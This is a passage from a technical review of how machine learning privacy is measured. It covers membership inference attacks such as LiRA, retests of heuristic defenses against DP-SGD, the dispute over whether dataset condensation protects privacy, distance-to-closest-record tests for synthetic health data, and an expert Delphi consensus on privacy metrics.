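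By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can beat a threshold on the true likelihood ratio at the same false positive rate (FPR). LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses a single number from the model and assumes that number follows a bell curve. Even so, at an FPR of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 2.2% for the best of the earlier attacks that Carlini and colleagues retested.

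### Why an average hides the people most at risk

That 8.4% is a share of all members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that a person whose record leaks will hardly care whether the model also exposes 0.1% or 10% of the others. They make the point with a deliberately terrible defense called name-and-shame. It picks one person in advance and outputs 1 if that person's record is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. It reveals nothing about anyone else. In a standard test, where half of the |D| records are members, every attack on it satisfies

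TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

With 100 records, there are 50 members. When the chosen person is one of them, the attacker identifies 2% of the members with certainty. This happens half the time, so the average gain is 1%, and at an FPR of 0.1% the true positive rate (TPR) is at most 1.1%. With 50,000 records the limit is 0.102%, barely above the 0.1% from blind guessing. The defense gets a nearly perfect score because the larger test adds people it never put at risk, but the chosen person is as exposed as before. A differential privacy analysis would reveal this, since the procedure satisfies no guarantee with a delta below one.

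Real models show a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the attack's success on each picture. At an FPR of 0.1%, the average TPR was 4%, but the TPR for the most exposed picture was 99.9%. The most exposed pictures had wrong labels (people labeled "truck"), were ambiguous, or were unusual for their class, such as a boat on land.

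Few teams can train 20,000 models to test one defense. Aerni and colleagues train 64 models and use 500 canaries, which are records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real records. Each canary has a one-half probability of being in each model's training data. Guessing whether each canary was used to train each model gives 32,000 guesses. About 16,000 of these concern absent canaries, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 16 false positives, which is enough to measure.

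The TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. The 500 most exposed real pictures give a TPR of only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. Pictures with random wrong labels give a TPR close to the worst case of 99.9%. Canaries should also have little effect on one another. If all 500 were boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and could classify them without memorizing any of them. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they contain no pattern to learn.

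### Five defenses, retested

Aerni and colleagues then applied this test to five heuristic defenses, meaning methods that come with no formal guarantee:

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident, and replaces the confidence scores it gives users with random ones in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training error from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate, for each record, only the models that did not train on that record.
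- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains a teacher model on the private data and then a student model on synthetic images that the teacher labels.
- Self-supervised learning (SSL) first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features, on unlabeled pictures, and then fits a simple classifier on top. Nobody designed it as a privacy defense, but it shows what can go wrong when an attack ignores how a model learned. The study includes two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

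Besides averaging over all records, earlier evaluations had used attacks that were weak or weren't adapted to the defense. For example, LiRA relies on confidence scores, which HAMP scrambles. Aerni and colleagues ignored HAMP's scores and checked only whether the model correctly labeled 18 slightly altered copies of a picture. For SSL, they attacked the encoder directly, because it tends to produce more similar features for two altered copies of a picture if it was trained on that picture. This change alone tripled the TPR for SimCLR on ordinary pictures.

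Aerni and colleagues also adapted the canaries. Mislabeled pictures don't work as canaries for an encoder trained without labels, so they planted pictures from ImageNet, a different photo collection. For SELENA they used mislabeled pictures that had a duplicate elsewhere in the data. SELENA labels each record using only models that weren't trained on it, but some of the models it uses for the duplicate were trained on the mislabeled picture and pass on the wrong label. Aerni and colleagues found several such pairs in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's designers had thought them unlikely in practice.

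Earlier studies had also used weak baselines. None of the five original evaluations compared its defense with a DP-SGD model that exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used the latest training techniques and tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, which meant giving up any useful privacy guarantee. They reasoned that the comparison was fair because heuristic defenses have no guarantee either. All rates below are at an FPR of 0.1%.

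| Method | Test accuracy | TPR, standard attack on ordinary records | TPR, adapted attack on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
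| DP-SGD, highest accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defense | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The new test found between 7 and about 55 times as much leakage from the five defenses as the standard test did. DFKD looked like the most private of the five under the standard test, but under the new one only RelaxLoss leaked more. Its student model is trained only on synthetic images, and some earlier papers on this kind of distillation had argued that it was private because those images don't look like the real ones.

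The medium-accuracy DP-SGD model leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five heuristic defenses, and was slightly more accurate. Its epsilon is above 3,000, and the high-accuracy version's is above 100 million. Judged by epsilon, both models would count as practically unprotected, even though they protected the canaries better than any of the heuristic defenses. This is probably the best evidence that a benchmark needs attack scores even for methods with a privacy guarantee.

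DP-SGD loses its lead at the highest accuracies. When Aerni and colleagues pushed it towards 92% accuracy, the TPR on canaries jumped to 63.2%, worse than the 52.7% for SELENA, which was also more accurate. Neither figure is acceptable for medical records. It may be impossible to do much better without extra public data, because a model sometimes has to memorize rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

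The comparison covers only one dataset, and the team chose its attacks and canaries by informed guesswork. It also favors DP-SGD, because the SSL figures assume an attacker with direct access to the encoder, whereas the attack on DP-SGD used only the finished model's outputs.

### What newer studies have changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 again found the gap between the average record and the most exposed one. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites these studies but also identifies two errors in how researchers usually calculate attack scores.

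One error comes from drawing all the shadow models' training sets from a single limited pool. The sets overlap, so the models resemble each other more than they would if each had fresh data, and the two bell curves look too narrow. If each set contains half the pool, the measured variance due to the choice of data is about half its true value. If that is the only source of variation, an attack with a true AUC of 0.70 appears to have an AUC of 0.77. This bias probably does not inflate Aerni and colleagues' results much. When they kept nearly all the training data the same across shadow models, which should make the bias worse, the attack's success barely rose.

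The other error affects them more directly. Researchers usually pool the scores of many records and set one threshold for all. With an overall FPR of 0.1%, the rate can then be much higher for some records and almost zero for others. Jälkö and colleagues show that this can change which defense looks more private. Aerni and colleagues pooled their canary scores this way. The gap between HAMP and DP-SGD is probably too large for a correction to reverse, but the two-point gap between RelaxLoss and DFKD is weak evidence that either is more private.

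Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They suspect that LiRA looks powerful partly because researchers attack badly trained models. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier as in the original LiRA experiments, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With standard techniques against overfitting, such as altering the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network, the figure fell to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet lowered it to 0.5%. Test accuracy rose at each step, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%.

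Evaluators usually choose the attack's threshold using the target model's scores for known members, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set the threshold from shadow models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, and assumed that only 1% of the people under suspicion were in the training data. Under these conditions, about 67% of LiRA's positive predictions were correct on average against the model with standard protection from overfitting, and about 49% against the one pretrained on ImageNet.

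These results weaken the claim that ordinary models leak a lot on average, but they don't answer Aerni and colleagues' main objection, because the 2.7% and 0.5% are averages over all pictures. DFKD also looked safe on average, at 1.3%. The stricter threshold fairly describes today's attacker, but a hospital auditing its own model might still prefer to assume a stronger one, since it can't recall the model if someone later finds a better way to set thresholds.

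LiRA's results also vary with the random seeds, which makes it harder to use for deciding which patients need extra protection. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole attack 12 times, changing only the seeds. Together the runs flagged 4,833 pictures as exposed, but all 12 agreed on only 367 of them. Ranking the pictures by how well the attack separated members from non-members was more stable, though the runs still disagreed about the very top of the list.

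### The dispute over dataset condensation

Attack scores have also misled researchers about data-reduction methods. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) claimed that dataset condensation, or distillation, protects privacy as a side effect of making training more efficient. Its main method, distribution matching, starts with a few images, either random noise or real pictures, and adjusts them until their average features match those of the full dataset. Randomly initialized neural networks compute these features. The paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

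Dong and colleagues gave both a theoretical and an experimental argument. In a simplified linear setting, they derived that one record's influence on a model trained on m condensed images from n originals is on the order of m/n. Their experiments measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10, when condensation started from random noise and reduced the dataset to 1% of its size, the advantage was about 1.1%, with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. Training on a random 1% of the real pictures gave the attacker an advantage of 92.8%. They also warned that condensation leaks information if it starts from real pictures, which gave the attacker an advantage of 64.2% in the same setting.

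Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, replied that the comparison used two different tests. Dong and colleagues attacked the whole dataset for the condensed data, but only the selected pictures and an equal number of unselected ones for the random 1%. When Carlini and colleagues attacked the whole dataset for the random 1% too, the advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%, statistically no different from the 1.1% Dong and colleagues reported for condensation.

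Both figures for the random 1% are meaningful, but they measure different things. A hospital that deletes 99% of its records and trains on the rest gets an excellent average score, because the attacker can't find patients whom the model never saw. The attacker can still find most of the patients who remain. Any benchmark that scores record selection by an average over all patients will give better scores for deleting records, much as the standard test gives name-and-shame a better score when the dataset is larger.

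The protection also reduced accuracy. A model trained on the condensed pictures reached 59%, against more than 96% for the best models trained on the full data. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr trained the same network with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8 and reached 61%. They conclude that DP-SGD is better in every respect. That is slightly too strong for their own model, which had a measured attack advantage of 2.8%, although the margins of error overlap. Two earlier DP-SGD models support the conclusion better. They reached 64% and 66% at an epsilon of 2, and according to the reply, the attack advantage against them is below 0.8%.

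Dong and colleagues also converted their attack results into an "empirical epsilon" of 2.30 for a different image dataset, and compared it with the epsilons of DP methods. The conversion takes the logarithm of TPR divided by FPR, which, with enough repetitions, gives a lower limit on the true epsilon. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that the two quantities differ, but they used theirs as if it were an upper limit, and they calculated it from a single point on the attack's curve without a confidence interval. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr show how badly an average can mislead. An attacker might identify 10% of members with certainty, never falsely label anyone in that part of the population as a member, and guess about everyone else. If half the guesses are "member", the TPR is 55% and the FPR 45%, which gives an empirical epsilon of only 0.2.

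Their last experiment tested a worst case. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 that were identical except that one class contained a single picture in one version and two in the other. After they condensed each version, starting from random noise, an attacker could tell the two apart every time. The theory didn't establish privacy either. In the linear setting, the method only shifts the starting images so that their average matches the real one, and the derivation assumes a randomness in training that would already guarantee differential privacy.

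Later evidence does not support the original claim either. The canary results for DFKD show that a model can leak heavily even when it learns only from synthetic images, although DFKD distills a model rather than a dataset. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025), a theoretical study, explicitly avoids claiming that condensation provides provable privacy and warns against confusing resistance to attacks with a guarantee. Unless it adds differential privacy, a hospital that wants to share distilled data should treat that data as unprotected.

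### Weak attacks, old scores and expensive tests

A low attack score can mean that a model is private or that the attack is poor. Staab and colleagues list how far known attacks fall short of the best possible one as an open question. For example, the label-only attack found 28.5% of HAMP's canaries, but LiRA found more than twice as many when Aerni and colleagues removed the scrambling of confidence scores and attacked the underlying model. They suspect that a more computationally intensive label-only attack could find as many as LiRA did, in which case HAMP's score is too low and it may not do better than the other four defenses.

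Scores also go out of date. One of the first membership attacks, from 2017, finds 0.3% of members on the same CIFAR-10 models where LiRA finds 8.4%. A defense tested in 2018 could therefore have a much lower (better) published score than an identical one tested in 2022. High scores are more durable, since a better attack can only raise them. To keep the rankings fair, a benchmark's maintainers would have to store every model and attack them all again whenever a stronger attack appeared.

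Scores for the same attack differ between papers. LiRA's average TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, against CIFAR-10 classifiers with no privacy defense, is 8.4% in Carlini and colleagues' comparison, 10.3% in Jebreel and Sánchez's, and 4% and 13.4% in two experiments by Aerni and colleagues. The models, their training and the number of shadow models all varied. The range of scores is wider than the differences between most of the defenses in the standard test, so readers can't compare defenses from different papers by attack scores alone.

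Shadow models also take a long time to train. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model. At that speed, training one at a time, 64 shadow models take over six hours, 256 take about a day, and the 20,000 models behind the record-by-record results take 83 days. These are small networks, and a company that spends months training a language model can't train 64 more to audit it. Data-reduction methods can take a lot of computation to test even at a small scale, because every shadow model needs its own reduced dataset. Dong and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 shadow models for distribution matching but only 64 for a slower condensation method, and left out a third method.

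Researchers have looked for tests that need less computation. The most ambitious is the one-run audit, which Steinke and colleagues proposed in 2023. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, trains a single model, and then guesses the result of every coin flip. With 500 canaries, about 250 would be absent, so wrongly guessing that just one of those was included gives an FPR of 0.4%, and the auditor can't measure anything at an FPR of 0.1%. Adding thousands of canaries helps but risks changing the model and letting the canaries affect one another. Jälkö and colleagues cite two analyses from 2025 according to which the reliability of one-run audits is fundamentally limited. They add that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries, which is a problem for any audit that uses canaries.

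Jebreel and Sánchez suggest dividing the model's average error on new data by its average error on the training data, a test that requires no attack. For their three CIFAR-10 models, this ratio fell from 71 to 1.9 and then 1.4 as LiRA's success fell from 10.3% to 2.7% and 0.5%. A hospital could compute it in minutes, and a ratio as high as 71 is a clear warning. The ratio is less useful for ranking methods. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, a model with a ratio of 1.8 leaked less than one with a ratio of 1.5. And because the ratio is an average, a model could completely memorize a handful of patients' records without noticeably changing it.

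## The case for disclosure tests against a baseline

A hospital that wants to publish a synthetic version of its patient records has to decide whether to release one particular table, and training dozens of extra models to attack that table would take far more computing than making it did. Statisticians and health-data custodians who advise on such releases usually ask the narrower question of how much more an outsider could learn about people whose records went into the table than about similar people whose records did not. They call this extra knowledge disclosure.

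Disclosure tests compare how accurately someone can infer facts about people in the data with how accurately they can do so for people who aren't in it, because any useful table reveals something about everybody. Dwork reasoned the same way when she did not attribute a smoker's higher insurance premiums to the smoker's participation in a study. When a hospital releases a table, only the additional accuracy for its own patients counts against the release.

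### Distance to closest record

In practice, many organizations run a simpler test called distance to closest record (DCR). For a synthetic record s and a training set T,

DCR(s) = the smallest value of dist(s, t) over all records t in T.

The distance is usually the Euclidean distance between the numerical attributes, plus one for every categorical attribute that differs. Suppose the hospital rescales age so that 100 years equals 1. A synthetic patient who is two years older than the closest real patient and has a different diagnosis then has a DCR of 1.02.

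A short distance proves little by itself, since real patients resemble one another too. Better versions of the test therefore use a holdout set, which consists of real records that the hospital keeps away from the generator. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst measures the distance from each synthetic record to the training data, does the same for each holdout record, and compares the two lists at the 5th percentile:

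pass if DCR₅%(synthetic, training) ≥ DCR₅%(holdout, training).

A synthetic table passes if the records most similar to those of the hospital's patients are no closer to them than the records of comparable people outside that group are. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes another version, which measures the share of synthetic records that lie closer to a training record than to a holdout record. If the training and holdout sets are the same size, a share of 50% or less suggests that the generator's output is not biased toward its training records.

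This test is appealing because it needs no extra models, produces a number that a manager can understand, and catches a generator that simply copies its training data. Steier and colleagues, who worked for the synthetic-data company Gretel.ai, call it easily interpretable and list many users in universities and industry. According to Yao and colleagues, several recent papers on diffusion models (generators that turn random noise into records step by step) rely on DCR alone for their privacy claims.

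### Tables that pass and still leak

Yao and colleagues checked the test against membership inference attacks. They ran three older generators on three public tables, from a US census, a UK census and a Portuguese bank, producing more than 10,000 synthetic datasets across nine setups. The simplest generator draws each column independently from its observed frequencies. BayNet learns which columns depend on which, and CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other. In each setup, the team attacked 100 records that a scoring rule had flagged as unusual and probably exposed.

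For each of these target records, the team trained 1,000 shadow generators on other data from the same population, adding the target to half of the training sets. They counted how many synthetic records matched the target on random subsets of its attributes, and trained a classifier to tell from these counts whether a generator's training data had included the target. They then tested the classifier on the output of 1,000 more generators. A target's AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a table generated with the target in the training data than to one generated without it.

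In seven of the nine setups, every table passed DCR and two related tests, one that counts exact copies and one that compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest real records. The other two setups used BayNet, and 12% of the UK census tables and 0.4% of the bank tables failed at least one of the three tests. Yet in most setups the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a large share of the 100 records, and above 0.8 for some. Leaving out the UK census tables that failed made no meaningful difference to the attack's success. For BayNet on the US census data, every table still passed when the cut-off was moved from the 5th percentile to any other point between 0 and 10%.

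The record with the highest AUC, 0.94, shows how a distance measure can miss a leak. It belonged to the only person in the US census table whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables CTGAN produced when it had trained on this record, and in none of those it produced when it hadn't. An attacker could therefore infer whether the record was in the training data by searching for the country's name, without using a classifier. But the country is one of 15 attributes, and a match on it shortens the distance no more than a match on sex. The synthetic records containing that country weren't even the ones closest to the target.

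The team also trained ten models with each of two diffusion generators, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. All 20 synthetic tables passed DCR, but on most of them an attacker who saw only synthetic data identified more than 5% of members without mistaking any of 200 non-members for members. With only 200 non-members tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. An attacker with full access to the model did better, but a hospital that publishes only a table doesn't give anyone that access.

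Some researchers rank generators by average distance, so Yao and colleagues also correlated it with the attacks' success. If greater distance meant more privacy, the correlations would be strongly negative. For TabDDPM they were 0.47 for the attacker who saw only data and 0.11 for the one with full access, and for ClavaDDPM they were 0.10 and −0.03. Each correlation comes from only ten tables, so even the −0.03 is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.65. The tables that passed the DCR test but still leaked are much stronger evidence against DCR than these correlations.

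Yao and colleagues show that passing DCR is no reason to call a table private, and they conclude that everyone should switch to membership inference attacks. But they never compared these attacks with the disclosure tests that statisticians prefer, and those statisticians also reject DCR, for their own reasons.

### Thirteen experts and eleven statements

In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) used the Delphi method, which is meant to find out where experts agree without letting the most prominent ones dominate. Panelists score statements anonymously, see how the group scored them, and score again. Thirteen privacy experts went through three rounds in 2024, with a long critical report by the organizers as background reading. The organizers counted a statement as agreed if the median score was above 3 out of 5 and the middle half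 of the scores spanned no more than one point. Ten of the eleven final statements met that standard.

The preprint, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), gives the votes as well as the medians reported in the journal article. The final-round votes were as follows.

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Unsure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing attribute disclosure with a baseline of people outside the data is meaningful | 13 | 0 | 0 |
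| Report F1 relative to blind guessing | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| When judging a generator, report results for single tables and across several | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Use current membership measures only if their assumptions about the attacker's targets hold | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Call relative attribute disclosure too high only if absolute accuracy is high too | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not report similarity scores such as DCR on their own | 11 | 2 | 0 |
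| Score all records, not a preselected "vulnerable" subset | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Do not rely on epsilon unless it is close to zero | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Count attribute disclosure only for people in the data | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Base the tests on attributes an attacker is likely to know | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Use a relative F1 of 0.2 as a starting point for thresholds | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Yao and colleagues found tables that passed similarity tests despite leaking private information. The organizers describe the opposite error, in which the tests would flag a table that leaks almost nothing. Suppose a table records the sex of 1,000 people and whether they are experts in privacy metrics, and the people are spread evenly over the four combinations. Nearly every synthetic record will be an exact copy of a real one, at a distance of zero. But each copy matches about 250 people, so it identifies nobody.

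The two panelists who opposed basing tests on likely knowledge argued that any attribute might be known to some attacker. But the organizers found that assuming an attacker who knows everything can make a table look safer than it is. They matched targets against synthetic versions of ten health datasets, using every possible combination of 20 attributes. On average, the attack became less successful as they required more attributes to match, because a synthetic record rarely agrees with a real one on everything. A clever attacker would search for the best subset of attributes. The attack that Yao and colleagues used already relies on random subsets, so the two camps disagree less on this point than it seems.

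### Relative F1

Studies of synthetic data often score membership inference with F1, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's accusations that are right) and recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An attacker who never looks at the synthetic table can call everyone a member and score F_naive = 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of members among the targets. The relative score subtracts this blind guess:

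F_rel = (F1 − F_naive)/(1 − F_naive).

An F1 of 0.3 can indicate a privacy leak even though it looks low. If only 0.5% of the targets are members, blind guessing scores 0.01, so the relative F1 is 0.29.

The share of members among an attacker's targets depends on the population the attacker picks them from. In one of the organizers' simulations, the data contain 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. An attacker who already knows that the targets have HIV, and concludes that those who match a synthetic record are in the data, is right 46% of the time. An attacker who picks targets from all 322,835 young residents, hoping to discover who has HIV, is right 0.3% of the time. The synthetic table did not help either attacker do better than guessing. Pilgram and colleagues complain that many papers warn about the second attacker but measure the risk from the first.

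Relative F1 doesn't fully solve the problem it was designed for, because it still changes with the share of targets who are members. Suppose an attack flags 60% of members and 30% of non-members. If one target in ten is a member, the attack's F1 is 0.28, blind guessing scores 0.18 and the relative F1 is 0.12. If half the targets are members, as in most published tests, F1 rises to 0.63, but blind guessing scores 0.67 and the relative F1 drops to −0.11. The attack now appears worse than blind guessing, even though it still flags members at twice the rate of non-members. A benchmark would do better to report the true and false positive rates, which don't change with the share of members. AUC doesn't either, and Pilgram and colleagues point out that it needs no such correction.

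### Epsilon and the missing threshold

The organizers' first statement on epsilon was that users should prefer generators without differential privacy to the DP generators then available. Seven of the thirteen panelists agreed, and between rounds the organizers replaced it with a statement that epsilon is an inadequate measure at any value. The final version makes an exception for values close to zero and says that custodians should test DP synthetic data like any other. The two panelists who remained unsure thought "small" values should be enough, but the papers the organizers reviewed differ on what counts as small. One uses 0.1, another calls anything below 10 acceptable, and some government releases have used values above 18.

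Under the panel's statement, supporters of a formal guarantee can still use DP. Test results can also favor DP, as they did when Aerni and colleagues attacked the medium-accuracy DP-SGD model.

The proposed threshold of 0.2 for relative F1 was the only statement that ended in uncertainty. The organizers had taken the number from earlier papers, one of them by El Emam, who co-designed the study. They softened the wording twice, from an "acceptably low" value to a default and then to an "anchor", but support went from five panelists to three and then four. Some panelists objected to any general threshold. The right value depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and what patients have consented to, and these panelists feared that users would adopt the number without considering these factors. Others saw too little evidence for 0.2 in particular. It was also unclear whether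 the threshold should apply to an average or to the worst case.

Two thresholds for attribute disclosure didn't reach the last round. The organizers had derived them from labels such as "poor" and "good" in the literature on medical prediction, and eventually conceded that this evidence did not directly concern privacy. A hospital that follows the panel's advice therefore gets a measurement without a pass mark. DCR gives a clear yes or no, which probably helps explain why people keep using it.

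### A worked baseline

The only unanimous vote was on attribute disclosure, in which an attacker uses what they know about a person to infer something sensitive. Suppose the hospital makes its synthetic table from 1,000 patients and holds out 1,000 similar ones. Half of each group has the disease.

1. Choose the attributes that an acquaintance might know, such as age, sex and ZIP code.
2. For each patient in the data, find the synthetic record that matches best on those attributes, and guess that the patient has the same diagnosis.
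3. Do the same for each held-out patient.
4. Subtract the success rate for held-out patients from the rate for patients in the data.

Say the guesses are right for 700 of the patients in the data and 600 of the held-out patients. A coin would get 500. The ten points between the coin and the held-out patients are general medical knowledge, and the relative disclosure is

A_members − A_non-members = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

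With groups of this size, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the leak is real. With 100 patients in each group, the margin would be about 13 points, and the hospital couldn't tell this leak from chance.

Giomi and colleagues proposed a different formula in 2023. It divides the gap by the room for improvement above the baseline, which gives 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The choice of formula can change how tables rank. A second table with a success rate of 95% and a baseline of 90% has a gap of only 0.05 but a ratio of 0.5, so it ranks as safer than the first table by the gap but twice as bad by the ratio. Pilgram and colleagues prefer the gap because they think the ratio makes a table look worse when outsiders can learn a lot about medicine from it.

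That objection is weaker than it looks. If a generator copies some patients outright and leaks nothing about the others, the attacker is right about every copied patient and about 60% of the rest. In that case, 700 correct guesses imply 250 copied patients, or a quarter of the table, which is exactly the ratio. On the same assumption, the second table would contain 500 copied patients, and a five-point gap would badly understate the problem. The gap is easier to defend if the table instead leaks a little about everyone. The hospital usually won't know which kind of leak it has, and both the gap and the ratio are easy to report.

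The panel also wanted absolute accuracy taken into account. AUCs of 0.9 for members and 0.6 for non-members have the same gap as AUCs of 0.55 and 0.25, but the attacker learns much about the members only in the first case.

Some disagree that people outside the data have no grounds for complaint. Pilgram and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which inferences about such people could count as personal information under California's privacy law. Under the panel's definition, a table that lets insurers predict a stigmatized illness in anyone has zero disclosure if it predicts equally well for people inside and outside the data. The panel left that kind of harm to ethical review.

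### Who sat on the panel

The organizers invited eleven experts from the editorial board of the journal *Transactions on Data Privacy* and the committee of the Privacy in Statistical Databases conference. They invited nine more whom those experts or the organizers recommended. Thirteen of the twenty accepted. This selection method probably favored people who work on releasing statistical tables over people who attack machine learning models. The panel had no patients or ethicists because the organizers wanted technical judgments. Regulators from six countries commented on the background report but didn't vote.

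Khaled El Emam helped design the study, proposed the blind-guess baseline for F1 in earlier work, and voted on the panel. He also owns shares in a company that bought his synthetic-data software business. Another panelist, Puja Myles, led the development of synthetic health data that a UK agency licenses for a fee. The paper declares both interests, which give some reason for caution about a framework that could make synthetic data easier to release. However, most of the panel declined to endorse the threshold El Emam had used, and the framework calls for more testing than many vendors carry out.

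The study's design is a bigger reason for caution. The organizers wrote the statements that panelists judged and supplied arguments for them. The rounds stopped when a statistical test found no significant change in the scores, which is an easy result to get with thirteen people. Expert agreement also doesn't show that the recommended tests catch leaks in practice, and Pilgram and colleagues left case studies with real data to later work.

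### All records or the most exposed ones

The panel advises scoring every record, but attack researchers test chosen ones. Yao and colleagues attacked 100 preselected records per setup, and Aerni and colleagues planted canaries chosen to be as exposed as possible.

Pilgram and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance which records are exposed, so you have to score them all to find the most exposed one. A patient with a rare combination of age and ZIP code may have an ordinary diagnosis that the table doesn't reveal. Another with a rare diagnosis may be safe because everyone who resembles them has a common one, so the attacker guesses wrong. Pilgram and colleagues also think that researchers confuse exposure with harm when they select, say, HIV patients. Disclosure would hurt those patients more, but it isn't necessarily more likely.

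Attack researchers reply that an average over all records hides the people who need protection most, as the name-and-shame defense showed. The test in the worked example would miss a generator that had copied only five patients, because the number of correct guesses would rise only from 600 to 602, well within the margin of error. The other reason for using disclosure tests is the amount of computation that attacks can require. The attack that Yao and colleagues used needs 1,000 shadow generators for each target, or up to a million for a table of 1,000 patients.

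They tested all 1,000 training records in one case, BayNet on the US census data. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on 200 records and at least 0.8 on 54 of them. Preselection found exposed records more often than random sampling would, but the panel was right to distrust it, because a list of 100 records had to miss at least half of the 200. The other 800 records showed little or no leakage, so an average over the whole table could have looked reassuring even though the attack succeeded against dozens of people.

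The two positions are compatible in principle, since a hospital could score everyone and then report the worst cases. Pilgram and colleagues mention the maximum score and the share of records above a limit as possible summaries. But the low-compute baseline test yields only one right or wrong guess per patient. If the guess is right, the hospital can't tell whether the generator leaked the diagnosis or the patient was simply easy to predict. To tell the difference, it needs a separate baseline for each patient, using generators trained without that patient's data.

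The shadow-model design behind LiRA could provide this baseline. The hospital could train 64 generators on random halves of its data, so that each patient's record is in about 32 of the training sets. It could then compare the attacker's success on each patient with and without that record. Chance could shift the difference by about 25 percentage points for any one patient, and about two dozen patients in a table of 1,000 could look exposed when they are not. The test would therefore find copied records but not slight leaks, and the hospital would have to repeat it on the flagged patients.

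To settle the dispute, researchers would need to score every record this way for several generators and real health tables, and check how many of the most exposed patients each preselection rule finds. A rule that found nearly all of them on tables it wasn't designed for would justify the shortcut. Researchers would also need to measure attribute disclosure for the same patients. Yao and colleagues treat membership inference as an upper bound on what other attacks can learn, while the panel wants both measured. If the patients whose membership is easiest to detect are not the ones whose diagnoses leak, canaries chosen for a membership attack would be the wrong records for testing attribute disclosure.

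## The case against any single measure

Disclosure tests measure what a published table reveals about the people in it, but a hospital can lose data in other ways. Its cloud provider might copy the training records, a thief might steal its archive, and a new patient who wants a prediction has to submit data that no test of the training set covers. Some researchers therefore reject a single measure of privacy, because methods protect different people from different attackers, and in their view a method can do well against one attacker while offering no protection against another.

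Staab and colleagues develop this view in the most detail. They count a change to the data as minimization if it leaves any one attacker with less information, and they decline to rank methods because the best choice depends on the use.

### Six attacker positions

The framework covers data as it moves from the patient to the hospital, then to the cloud provider and into the finished model. At each stage, the attacker may be an outsider or one of the organizations, so a patient who distrusts the hospital can treat it as the attacker when the data is collected.

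| What the attacker sees | Methods that help |
|---|---|
| Training records as patients submit them | Local DP, encryption on the patient's device, asking for less; federated learning in part |
| Training records that the hospital has prepared for the cloud provider | Coarsening, feature selection, synthetic data; record selection for the patients it drops |
| A new patient's data on its way to the hospital | Fewer or coarser questions, encryption, local DP |
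| A new patient's data that the hospital has prepared for the cloud provider | Coarsening, feature selection |
| Whatever the hospital keeps in storage | Any of these methods, if the hospital keeps only the reduced or encrypted data |
| The finished model | DP training; several data-reduction methods help somewhat, but without a guarantee |

A defense applied at one stage often protects later stages but not earlier ones. For example, if patients never reveal their exact ages, those ages can't leak from the hospital's storage. Encryption is an exception because it protects data during collection but not against someone who holds the finished model.

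Counting how much data a method removes isn't enough to compare methods either. Suppose the hospital has 20 attributes for each of 1,000 patients, and removes half of these 20,000 values before sending the rest to the cloud provider. If it drops 500 patients (horizontal minimization), a thief who intercepts the data gets all 20 attributes for the other 500. If it drops ten attributes (vertical minimization), the thief gets the remaining ten for every patient. Vertical methods can also keep an attribute but make it coarser or add noise to it. Only vertical methods are of much use at prediction time, because each new patient must submit a record to get a prediction.

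### Who gets the protection

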